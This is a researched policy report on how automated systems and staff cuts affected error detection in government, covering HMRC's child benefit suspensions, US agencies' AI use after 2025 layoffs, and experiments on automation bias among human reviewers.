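The government paid for 180 extra staff to expand the work. HMRC had planned to use officers from tax credits, an older benefit that closed in April 2025, because they already knew compliance work. Those officers were not released in time, so HMRC used temporary staff and judged the PAYE check too complicated for them. At a workshop in May, operations, analysis and policy staff decided to move the check to the end of the process, after HMRC had stopped the payments and asked for evidence.

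HMRC has given two reasons for dropping the safeguard. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the purpose was to "streamline" the process, but HMRC told the auditors that the main reason was staffing. Both can be true, since skipping a difficult step makes a process quicker, but they suggest different remedies. HMRC needs stricter rules about removing safeguards if it wanted speed, and should also have waited for experienced officers if it lacked them.

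HMRC was hiring staff, unlike the agencies in Canada and Denmark, which were cutting jobs to make way for software. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether automation removes experienced officials, but it shows that an agency can add employees and still lack people who can do a particular check.

No senior official had approved the change. HMRC's internal auditors found that the scheme had no single senior owner and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of moving the check. The cross-government board that had approved the data sharing did not know about the change. HMRC considered the check an internal matter outside the board's remit, but the board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes after a pilot.

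### Five years of travel instead of one

In the rollout, the Home Office also searched the previous five years of travel instead of the 12 months it had searched in the pilot. The data-sharing agreement allowed this, but nobody at HMRC had planned it, and HMRC discovered the difference only after the rollout had begun. The search matched about the same share of claimants as before, so the totals looked normal.

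The letters looked odd to the people who received them. The Detail's *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (2025) reports that Mark Toal, a health worker in Belfast, had to account for a 2022 holiday and find boarding passes he had thrown away long ago. Some of the children concerned had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad. Faults like this are easier to see in a single case than in a monthly total, and an experienced officer who opened a few of these files would probably have asked why HMRC was investigating such old trips.

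HMRC also lengthened the form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, from 14 questions to 73. It had learned from the pilot that it needed more information about people who might keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. It didn't test the longer form first, and it sent it to everyone who had flown to those countries, including British citizens back from a week's holiday. Claimants had to supply bank statements, travel bookings, a school letter and a medical summary. Like Robodebt, the scheme made people prove a fact that the government could often have checked in its own records.

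### What the pilot and the rollout can show

Between August and October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped payments in all of them. The National Audit Office compared these results with the pilot's by counting every match HMRC investigated, including those the PAYE check removed.

| Outcome, as of April 2026 | Pilot | Share | First rollout | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 2,245 | 54% | 9,010 | 38% |
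| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 | 34% | 8,829 | 37% |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 | 13% | 5,327 | 22% |
| Undecided | 0 | 0% | 628 | 3% |
| Total investigated | 4,183 | 100% | 23,794 | 100% |

Something other than the missing check must have lowered the figure from 54 to 38 percent, because moving a check to a later stage does not change how many of the matched people live abroad. HMRC points out that it later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which the auditors agree probably lowered the standard of proof. The PAYE check it eventually restored was also simpler and more generous to claimants. The five-year search may have lowered the figure further by picking up people who had been away and come back. The auditors warn that the two stages are hard to compare, and nobody has established how much each cause contributed.

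If HMRC had run even the simplified version of the check first, at least 5,327 eligible families would have kept their payments, more than a third of the 14,156 it eventually cleared. The true number could be higher, because some people with a British job had already proved their case before HMRC reinstated the check. If the pilot's stricter check had again removed about 13 percent of matches, it would have spared only about 3,000. The National Audit Office's press summary mentions "over 8000" eligible claimants, a figure that appears to leave out those cleared by the PAYE check.

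Most of the eligible families would therefore have lost their payments anyway, because HMRC stopped the money before asking any questions, as it had in the pilot. PAYE payroll records do not cover parents who are self-employed or not working, so even an excellent officer could not have used the records to clear them. A month's notice would have protected them if they had replied.

The count of ineligible families is also uncertain, because HMRC ends the benefit of people who do not reply. It had found only about 1,000 people ineligible by the end of December 2025, but 9,600 by February, after it closed thousands of cases without a reply. A missing reply is better evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Michigan, since a family that has emigrated will often miss a letter, and one that has just lost its income has a strong reason to call. But some of these decisions were wrong. The Detail's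 *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that reviews and appeals overturned about 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility. By late July 2026 the rollout's total had fallen to 9,300, or 39 percent of closed cases, according to Marks's (2026) letter to the Treasury Committee.

### Flying home through Dublin

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 families in Northern Ireland, and 744 (90 percent) were eligible. Many people there fly from Dublin, in the Republic of Ireland, because flights are cheaper and more frequent, and there are no passport checks on the land border. A woman whom The Detail calls Maria flew from Belfast to Italy in May 2025 and came home through Dublin, so the Home Office had a record of her departure but not her return. Toal's family had taken the bus to Dublin and flown to England, and their flight back to Dublin looked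 like emigration. Both parents had jobs in Northern Ireland, so a PAYE check should have cleared them.

HMRC's pilot included enough cases from Northern Ireland to reveal the problem to anyone who compared the regions. According to The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, the travel data were wrong in almost 80 percent of the Northern Irish cases, against 46 percent across the whole pilot. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few for the problem to become apparent. But chance would almost never produce a gap that large in a group of 140, or even 50.

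An official who lived in Belfast could have predicted it without any statistics. So could Advice NI, an advice organization that HMRC funds, but HMRC had not consulted it about the pilot or the rollout. Veteran tax credits officers in England might have missed the problem too, because compliance experience doesn't provide local knowledge. But they would still have protected many of the families, because the PAYE check works for an employee whatever the reason for the bad travel record.

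HMRC was slow to learn how many people this affected. It first reported 346 enquiries in Northern Ireland and corrected the number to about 800 only in March 2026.

### From the first calls to a decision

HMRC had expected to catch mistakes early. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* describes internal documents in which officials called the risk of wrongly flagging families "remote" and "tolerable", and relied on weekly meetings to spot problems and halt the scheme if necessary. But HMRC mainly measured how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved. It had no targets for how claimants fared, and complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise.

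HMRC opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. If the same share of these families were eligible as in the whole rollout, it had already wrongly stopped about 1,200 payments by mid-September, when it began to work much faster. Claimants' calls rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October, growing faster than the number of open enquiries.

Some callers described the fault exactly. Maria said her tax records would show that she was still working in Belfast, but the person on the telephone told her to send the documents anyway because the department handling her case was very strict. That person had heard enough to close the case but had no authority to do so, like the Robodebt officers who could no longer correct a debt they doubted.

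HMRC recognized the problem in mid-October, through the calls and letters from members of parliament, according to the National Audit Office. The auditors do not mention any warning from HMRC's own caseworkers. The Detail, an investigative news site in Northern Ireland, reported on the Dublin cases in late October, and together with the Guardian soon found similar ones across Britain. On 29 October HMRC decided to restore the PAYE check (HM Treasury, *Child Benefit*, 2025). The Detail maintains that nothing changed until the press reported the problem, but the responsible minister said in answer to a parliamentary question that HMRC already knew about it (Tomlinson, *Child Benefit*, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since the calls probably raised the alarm and the publicity probably made the decision more urgent.

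The delay was short but affected thousands of families. In the week of 20 October, after learning of the problem, HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week. About 3,000 of those enquiries probably involved eligible families.

The Treasury Committee's main contribution was to make HMRC explain itself. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) records that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked about the stopped payments in the House of Commons on 4 November. Later that month she called HMRC "cavalier" with people's finances, and Marks apologized, according to BBC News' *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. HMRC's figures were still unreliable after that. Marks told the committee in January that 71 percent of the families were eligible, then lowered this to about 60 percent in March.

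HMRC corrected the cases quickly once it decided to. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, which left about 14,700 matches untouched. It trained the new staff to do a simplified PAYE check, and by 14 November they had applied it to every case. HMRC restored 5,327 payments without waiting for those families to send documents, and paid them the money they had missed.

This repair weakens HMRC's explanation for moving the check. Temporary staff could not match an experienced officer's judgment about a director's salary, but within about two weeks they could recognize an ordinary job. HMRC could have given them the simple cases in August and set the difficult ones aside. The shortage of experienced staff explains why HMRC could not repeat the pilot's check, but not why it started without any PAYE check.

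### Why it took weeks instead of years

HMRC restored the check about three months after the rollout began. Michigan used MiDAS without human review for 22 months, and Robodebt continued for more than four years. Several features of the child benefit scheme made its mistakes easier to notice and admit.

HMRC's letters told claimants what it believed had happened. Maria's said when she had left and for which country, and that HMRC had no record of her return. She could see at once that this was wrong. By contrast, few people who received a Robodebt letter could tell that their income had been averaged, and many of those accused in Michigan never saw the notice. Child benefit claimants also noticed the problem quickly because a regular payment stopped. The Danish dividend refunds involved neither an explanatory letter nor a stopped payment.

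The mistake of treating families on holiday as if they had emigrated was easy to explain to journalists and other outsiders who didn't know benefits law. Thousands of families, many of them with ordinary jobs, received similar letters within a few weeks and could compare their experiences. MPs heard from several constituents at once, and Dáire Hughes, the MP for Newry and Armagh, was soon helping 14 families.

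HMRC could also fix the problem easily, by restoring a check it had already used and keeping the rest of the scheme. In Australia, by contrast, officials who accepted the criticism would have had to admit that the government had no legal basis for the debts. HMRC still had reasons to resist, because the government was counting on about £350 million of savings over five years, and Law Centre NI called the suspensions arguably unlawful.

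The response looks much slower when measured by the number of families involved instead of by weeks. By 12 October HMRC had opened enquiries into about 13,600 families, some 8,000 of whom were probably eligible. The best-placed agency in the illustrative model needed only about 200 faulty cases to produce an effective warning. Software can create thousands of cases while people are still working out what the first complaints have in common, so a warning that takes ten weeks may be late even if it is early by historical standards.

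### HMRC's defence and the restart

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. That is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or nearly three years of benefit for a family with two children, so the estimate must include several years of payments. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year, but it also completed fewer enquiries than planned. Even after generous allowances for error, HMRC found thousands of ineligible families through the travel data. Its earlier methods had often missed people who moved abroad without telling it.

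HMRC also argues that the alternative is making all 6.9 million families reconfirm their eligibility regularly, which would trouble many more people. This is a good reason to select cases with data, but it does not justify stopping the payments first. HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026, and presents this as a sign that the harm was limited. But claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, so the total may be low partly because few applied.

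HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because a member of staff carried out each suspension and considered matters such as a request for more time. People were therefore involved throughout, but when they stopped a payment they had no payroll record to check the travel match against. Unlike the call workers in Allegheny County, they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

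In March 2026 HMRC restarted the checks with 50 new enquiries a week. It now checks PAYE first and gives families at least a month to reply before stopping payments. It has shortened the forms, added ferry and rail journeys to the data, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who travelled to the Republic. At first a separate team reviewed how staff had handled every case. HMRC said it would bring in experienced compliance officers gradually as it expanded the checks.

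By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, and that share may well rise. In the first rollout, only 8 percent of the cases closed by December were ineligible, because families who had stayed in Britain answered first.

HMRC has since made the new process permanent. Marks expects it to save less than the £350 million the government had planned, and HMRC is working with the Home Office on ways to reduce the shortfall. One proposal is to look for absences over a longer period, with safeguards for families whose time abroad came before their claim. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other British benefits, is considering using the same travel data.

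## United States federal agencies since 2025: job cuts alongside AI adoption

Several hundred thousand employees left the US federal government in 2025, while agencies adopted AI on a large scale. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, 445 of them "high-impact". Some of these systems run on language models, unlike the payroll and data-matching software in the earlier cases.

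In February 2025 the president told agencies to prepare large layoffs. Job cuts at these agencies could show whether losing staff makes an agency slower to notice faulty software, but the effect is hard to isolate because no comparable group of agencies kept its staff, and leaders, rules and priorities changed in the same months. Some of the people who would normally measure the effects were also leaving. In 2026 the administration removed the job protections of some career officials. Officials who are easy to dismiss may be less willing to report problems, though this is a prediction rather than a finding.

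### Which systems count as high-impact

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued new rules for federal AI. Under these rules, a system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people, for example their health or legal position. The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) lists the safeguards for such systems in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). Agencies must test the systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train staff, provide human oversight, offer appeals, and consult users and the public.

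As written, these safeguards cover detection, contestation and correction. But each agency classifies its own systems, and 88 percent of the reported uses fall outside the high-impact group. Many of those are probably harmless. The same rules also direct agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI. In *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Michael Karanicolas notes that agencies had until 2026 to put the minimum safeguards in place. Much of the experienced workforce had left before that deadline. Karanicolas expected oversight to be harder in agencies that had lost many experts, but he wrote too early to have evidence.

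### Social Security's phone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits to about 74 million people. It lost roughly 7,500 employees, or 13 percent, between January 2025 and January 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, an analysis by the left-leaning think tank CBPP. In the same year, the SSA greatly expanded a chatbot's role in answering its national phone line.

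KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that Social Security officials had tested a similar bot under the previous administration but had not thought it ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, then the agency's chief information officer, had wanted to clean up the policy data behind it first. John McGing, a former employee, called with an unusual question about preventing overpayments to his son, and the bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions. His call is weak evidence on its own, but the bot answers only 74 frequently asked questions, which explains why it failed him.

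*Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA OIG, 2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, is the best evidence on how the phone line performed. The audit confirmed that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. But the headline figure, the average speed of answer, counts callers who accept a callback as waiting zero minutes. The last row below is a rough estimate of the average wait, including callbacks, for everyone who reached an employee. The estimate assumes that the headline figure equals the share of callers who stayed on the line multiplied by their average wait.

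| Average wait | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Callers who stayed on the line | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min |
| Callers waiting for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min |
| Everyone who reached an employee (estimate) | 94 min | 136 min | 46 min |

By this estimate, the wait in September 2025 was more than six times the published figure, but it had halved in a year. The Social Security Administration (2025) presented the audit as proof of better service, while Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) led with the longer waits.

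The agency also said that it had served 68 million callers, 65 percent more than the year before. Employees answered about 33 million of those calls. The audit's totals imply that employees had answered about 38 million the year before, so automation accounts for the whole increase. The comparison is approximate because the auditors did not check the earlier year and SSA initially counted automated responses instead of calls. Another 25 million calls ended without service.

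An employee who answers the phone may hear about a fault that no menu option covers. If a bot takes the call, someone at the Social Security Administration (SSA) has to find the fault in the transcripts. SSA says it routinely reviews transcripts, which could reveal patterns that individual employees miss. But callers who speak only to the bot do not get the survey that follows a call with an employee, so they are not among the respondents, 87 percent of whom said SSA had resolved their problem on first contact.

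Staff also contributed more to the faster phone service than SSA's emphasis on technology suggests. SSA had begun using its new phone platform in August 2024, before the change of administration. In July 2025 it started moving about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phones, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. SSA OIG did not examine how this affected the employees' usual work. According to internal data obtained by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), SSA was scheduling 66 percent of disability appointments within 28 days in December, down from nearly 90 percent earlier in the year. Both the reassignments and the staff departures may have contributed to this decline.

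### A fault that field-office staff reported

SSA's phone platform sometimes sent callers to field offices that had no jurisdiction over their cases. On 1 August 2025, employees in New Brunswick, New Jersey, explained the problem to the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, during a visit. Four days later, a spokesperson told NPR that the problem did not exist. The agency then admitted the problem, as Michigan Public reports, and changed the code on the evening of 6 August. In a statement published by Gizmodo, SSA credited the employees' feedback and said the fault had affected an extremely small percentage of customers.

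The employees had seen the cases, recognized the fault and told someone who could get it fixed, and the fix took less than a week. But they were heard because the commissioner happened to visit, and the agency's spokesperson still did not know. It is unclear how long other offices had been dealing with the fault.

The evidence of wrong benefit decisions is weaker. DREDF (2026), a disability rights organization, reports from interviews that applications took longer and that SSA made more errors and denied more applications. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, cites a survey in which 65 percent of SSA employees said service quality had fallen over the past year. Advocates and employees are close to the work, but they also oppose the cuts, and neither source measures how many decisions were wrong.

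Automated fraud checks created more work for the remaining staff. From April 2025, beneficiaries had to prove their identity in person if software flagged a change to their bank details as anomalous. KFF Health News reported that a woman in Texas stopped receiving payments after her bank changed its routing number. She had to borrow from her family and travel half an hour to an office to correct the problem. SSA estimated that the rule would affect 5.8 million people and cost nearly $1.2 billion, mostly in staff time. A separate anti-fraud check on the phone lines found very little likely fraud, according to Government Executive's *Senate Democrats want more information on SSA's use of AI* (2025).

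The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in *Federal Telework* (2026) that the Social Security Administration (SSA) needed a plan to keep a workforce with the right skills. By June 2026, SSA had carried out none of the three recommendations GAO had made a priority a year earlier, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). GAO wanted SSA to address areas including preventing overpayments and managing technology spending.

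### The tax service and its advocate

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost a larger share of its staff. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), it had 102,113 employees in January 2025 and 75,702 by early June, and most of those who left took an incentive to go. As in the Dutch tax administration in 2016, managers had limited control over which expertise they lost.

An IRS office led by the National Taxpayer Advocate, Erin Collins, helps people with unresolved tax problems and reports recurring faults to Congress. The office shrank from 1,971 employees to 1,475 during 2025, a cut of 25 percent, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*. The IRS as a whole lost 27 percent of its employees. If the same number of taxpayers asked the office for help, each remaining employee would have about a third more cases and less time to look for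 what they had in common.

The 2025 tax season went well, but this is weak evidence that the IRS can manage with fewer people. Collins attributed the success partly to the IRS having started the season with its largest workforce in many years, and there were no major tax changes to implement. In January 2026 she predicted that most people would again have a smooth experience, but that those who ran into problems would find it harder to get help (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2026). The IRS also had to apply extensive new tax laws that year, so the job cuts would not be the only possible cause of any later rise in errors.

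Collins also reported widespread complaints about unhelpful AI tools, according to MeriTalk. These complaints are evidence of poor service rather than of wrong tax decisions. Averages could hide the harm she predicted, because they combine taxpayers with ordinary returns, who may never need an employee, with those whose returns the software has wrongly stopped, who need one badly.

### How a language model marked contracts for cancellation

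The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and pays outside companies for services such as laboratory work and internet connections. In February 2025 a presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined VA on 17 March through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting unit then run by Elon Musk. According to ProPublica (2025), a nonprofit news organization that obtained his code, he finished the first version of a contract-reviewing tool on his second day.

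The tool gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then reread the same text and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for something VA could cancel. He instructed the model to spare direct patient care and to flag services that VA could perform itself, but his instructions contained little about how VA worked or which contracts the law required.

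The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. These false values total about $37 billion, some 20 times the value of the 585 contracts whose cancellation VA had announced on 5 March. Anyone who added up the column or noticed the repeated number would have suspected a mistake, and correct values were available in public databases. Errors this uniform are easy to find, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

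The mistakes of judgment were harder to spot because each came with a plausible explanation. ProPublica found that the model had flagged internet service for VA offices because it was several steps removed from patient care. It also flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services". Another contract covered maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model flagged it for showing no evidence of clinical support, because the opening pages contained none of the details it was checking for. Michigan's program had made a similar mistake when it treated a claimant's silence as evidence of fraud.

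Lavingia added corrections to the tool's instructions after earlier runs, but ProPublica found that the corrections for past errors all concerned contracts the tool had failed to flag. Correcting only this kind of error will tend to make the tool recommend more cancellations over time, including more wrong ones.

### Which staff caught the errors

Lavingia acknowledged the wrong values and said VA staff later corrected them. He also said VA cancelled nothing without human review and that he would never recommend following his code's output blindly. VA described several layers of review by contracting experts and senior staff. Its employees were therefore the main safeguard, although the claim that they caught the wrong values comes from Lavingia alone. Many people inside VA told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions.

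The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica confirmed that VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One maintained a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, and another provided tools to measure and improve nursing care. VA would not release a full list, so it is unclear whether reviewers rejected the rest. It is also unclear whether the AI caused the confirmed cancellations, since a reviewer might have chosen the same contracts independently.

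Some of the best-known warnings about VA contract cancellations came before the AI tool existed. The Washington Examiner's *VA pauses contract cuts as department funding and staff get slashed* reports that a VA contracting official wrote in a February 2025 internal email that planned cancellations would halt chemotherapy and imaging services. VA paused the cuts and reduced its list from 875 contracts to 585. ProPublica reports that officials in Los Angeles saved a service contract by warning that "all chemotherapy" would otherwise stop. These cases show that experienced staff can stop a harmful cancellation, but not that they caught an AI error.

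VA employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and in one round before the AI review they had to do it in 255 characters. An employee could say in that space that chemotherapy would stop, but would find it much harder to explain why a hospital needs someone to maintain its cancer records, because the harm from losing them might take years to appear.

A reversal could also come too late to bring back the people who knew the work. VA restored some support contracts for its new health-record system, but a source told Federal News Network (2025) that many of the companies had already laid off staff.

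Reporters discovered the other major problem, that VA had used AI in this way at all. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that the department had not disclosed the tool's role before ProPublica obtained the code. In June 2025 three members of Congress complained that VA's lists of cancelled contracts were incomplete and full of errors. Democratic staff of a Senate committee counted 655 cancellations, dozens more than VA had listed, according to ProPublica. Senators later asked VA's inspector general to investigate.

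### The administration's case for efficiency

The administration argues that routine work takes up staff time that people with difficult cases need. If the phone bot handles a request for a replacement Medicare card, the caller avoids a queue and an employee is free to help someone else. When a member of Congress raised SSA's low staffing, Bisignano replied that the agency was also at "an all-time technological high". Callers can use the bot for simple services at any hour, and the phone audit confirms that waits fell.

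Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to use AI to speed up disability claims. The department received more than two million claims a year and took 130 days on average to decide one. A small pilot had let it process 3 percent of recent claims in under 30 days, and a senior official proposed raising that share to 30 percent and then higher. Slow human processing also harms people, since a disabled veteran can go without money for each month of delay. But the pilot's speed does not show how many of its decisions were right.

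VA also expected to redirect about $900 million from the 585 cancelled contracts to care and benefits, according to the Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025). Such figures can overstate savings. When GAO examined contract cancellations at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), it warned that any spending on replacement work would reduce the savings. DHS had partly ended one contract to which it had allocated nearly $167 million, then spent more than $48 million on continuing work, as FedScoop (2026) reports.

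Caputo, a law professor, thinks the administration is responding to a real problem: decades of required procedures have made government slow and hard to understand. He argues that AI could help outsiders examine how agencies reach their decisions, but he thinks the government is cutting its experts just as it needs more expertise.

### People whose job is to find faults

A claims officer may notice a fault while doing other work, but inspectors general, in-house technologists and civil rights staff are paid to look for faults. An agency can lose many front-line employees and still find its mistakes if these people remain. Losing them is harder to see in service figures, because closing an audit team does not lengthen phone waits.

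On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including VA's, without giving Congress the notice and reasons the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate them. VA has had a new inspector general since August 2025, according to VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

The inspectors' offices kept working. In November 2026 VA OIG listed 195 reports from the previous 12 months, and its review of AI chat tools criticized VA's leaders directly. SSA's office planned to study the agency's use of AI and the oversight it would need. The dismissals may still have made inspectors more cautious about which subjects they choose, and the number of published reports does not show whether they decided against any investigations.

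Losses among technologists were more lasting. On the first day of the new administration, DOGE took over the US Digital Service, which had helped agencies repair important software. On 1 March 2025 the government closed 18F, a team of designers and engineers who built software for other agencies and advised them on what to buy. Such staff could have told VA that 10,000 characters were too few to judge a contract. In December 2025 the administration announced Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms. It could restore numbers and skills, but new recruits will not remember why earlier projects failed.

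The federal staffing figures exclude contractors, some of whom corrected software faults. Benjamin Ambrose worked on a VA contract to fix errors between computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. After VA cancelled the contract, he told members of Congress that nobody was left to do the work and that veterans were "being locked out forever". VA maintained that its cancellations would not harm services.

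Civil rights offices look for differences between groups, which an official who sees only their own caseload may never notice, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In early 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs closed an office that worked on racial disparities in benefit awards, and the Social Security Administration dissolved its civil rights office and moved the duties to other units. The Department of Education dismissed about half of its civil rights staff. A court ordered it to bring them back, but higher courts then let the layoffs proceed. In December 2025 the department recalled some of these employees to help with a backlog of complaints.

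Courts could do little about most of the other losses. In July 2025 the Supreme Court allowed agencies to go ahead with large layoffs while lawsuits continued. Most employees who left the IRS had accepted an offer to leave, so judges had no dismissals to reverse in their cases.

### Fewer errors or fewer people looking

If agencies report fewer errors after the cuts, the software may have improved, or there may be fewer people to notice its mistakes. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, 2 percent of them wrong, and its staff check a random half, finding about 1,000 errors. After job cuts, they check only a quarter, and the error rate rises to 3 percent, so they find about 750. Reported errors have fallen by 25 percent, although actual errors have risen from 2,000 to 3,000. Readers could see this if the agency also published how many decisions its staff checked.

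VA gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that they can use with patient information. VA OIG examined 135 prompts that employees had shared with one another and found that 79 were clinical, most of them for writing medical notes. VA had classified Ambient AI Scribe, another tool that drafts medical notes, as high-impact and applied OMB's safeguards to it. It did neither for the chat tools, which its leaders compared to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that may be false.

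The inspectors cited a study in which AI-written clinical notes had a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent. Forty-four percent of the invented statements could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them. The rate depends on the model and the prompt, so it may not apply to VA. The inspectors documented a risk and a lack of monitoring, but did not report that a chat tool had harmed a patient.

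The Department of Veterans Affairs' system for reporting medical errors and near misses receives about 180,000 reports a year. Inspectors searched the system for mentions of AI and found none. The form had no category for AI, and staff had no way to tell afterwards which notes a chat tool had written. Someone reporting a wrong dose would probably file it as a medication error, even if the mistake began in an AI summary.

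An official at VA's patient safety centre had seen this gap. In 2025 the centre asked for an AI category on the form but got no decision. The official also tried to work with the teams introducing the tools but got only one meeting. VA's leaders began to involve the centre only after the inspectors published a warning in January 2026. The department has since agreed to add the category and train staff to recognize AI-related errors, with a target date of April 2027. Reports of AI errors will probably rise after that, even if the tools have become safer.

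## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

An agency that dismisses its reviewers loses a safeguard only if they would have caught the system's errors. Case histories such as Michigan's rarely show whether reviewers would have done so, because the investigators and the computer may have handled different kinds of cases. In an experiment, researchers can plant an error, show the same file to many people and count how many correct it.

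Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Nearly all the experiments test whether people follow bad advice, so they offer little evidence on whether people notice problems the system fails to flag. Some people show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. For example, an official might accept a fraud warning about an immigrant at once but look for an innocent explanation when the same warning concerns someone else.

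### Dutch civil servants and a disputed prediction

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people). But in the second experiment, they were more likely to follow a low prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

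The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test without a similar sample from before the scandal. If it is right, officials may become less alert as memory of the scandal fades.

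These results do not show that the civil servants were good at catching errors. The experiments measured whether people deferred more to a machine than to an expert, and someone who trusts both too readily would show no difference. In another experiment, 124 street-level police officers who received advice from a mock algorithm also showed no automation bias, but they were more inclined to trust the advice when it confirmed their own judgment. Staff like these would probably question mistakes that surprised them but accept output that matched their prejudices.

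### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a system they knew to be discriminatory (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game that showed how much borrowed money they would pay back. They then trained models to predict the results. A "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" one used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

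Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the models. The researchers warned those who had the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Random choices would have matched the advice about half the time, so participants were hardly following it blindly. The researchers described the behaviour as algorithm aversion.

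Even so, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the advice changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. A small influence on each decision can therefore produce a bias across many. If advice changes 50 of 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, all in the same direction, an even split becomes 550 to 450, although no single reviewer would look especially deferential.

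The professionals also had a financial reason to follow the biased model. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by always accepting the advice of either model. In interviews, participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Officials with a target for recovered debts may face a similar conflict, but hiring people to do sums is very different from deciding a benefit claim.

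### Harsh grades from a machine

A newer experiment did find that people deferred more to AI than to a colleague, but only when the scores erred in one direction. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, which they attributed to a person or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from an objective rating.

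When a score was too harsh, the error left after teachers corrected it was 22 percent larger if they believed that AI, rather than a colleague, had set it. For example, if teachers left a colleague's harsh score 10 points too low on average, they would leave an AI's about 12 points too low. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' belief that the AI was more capable and responsible.

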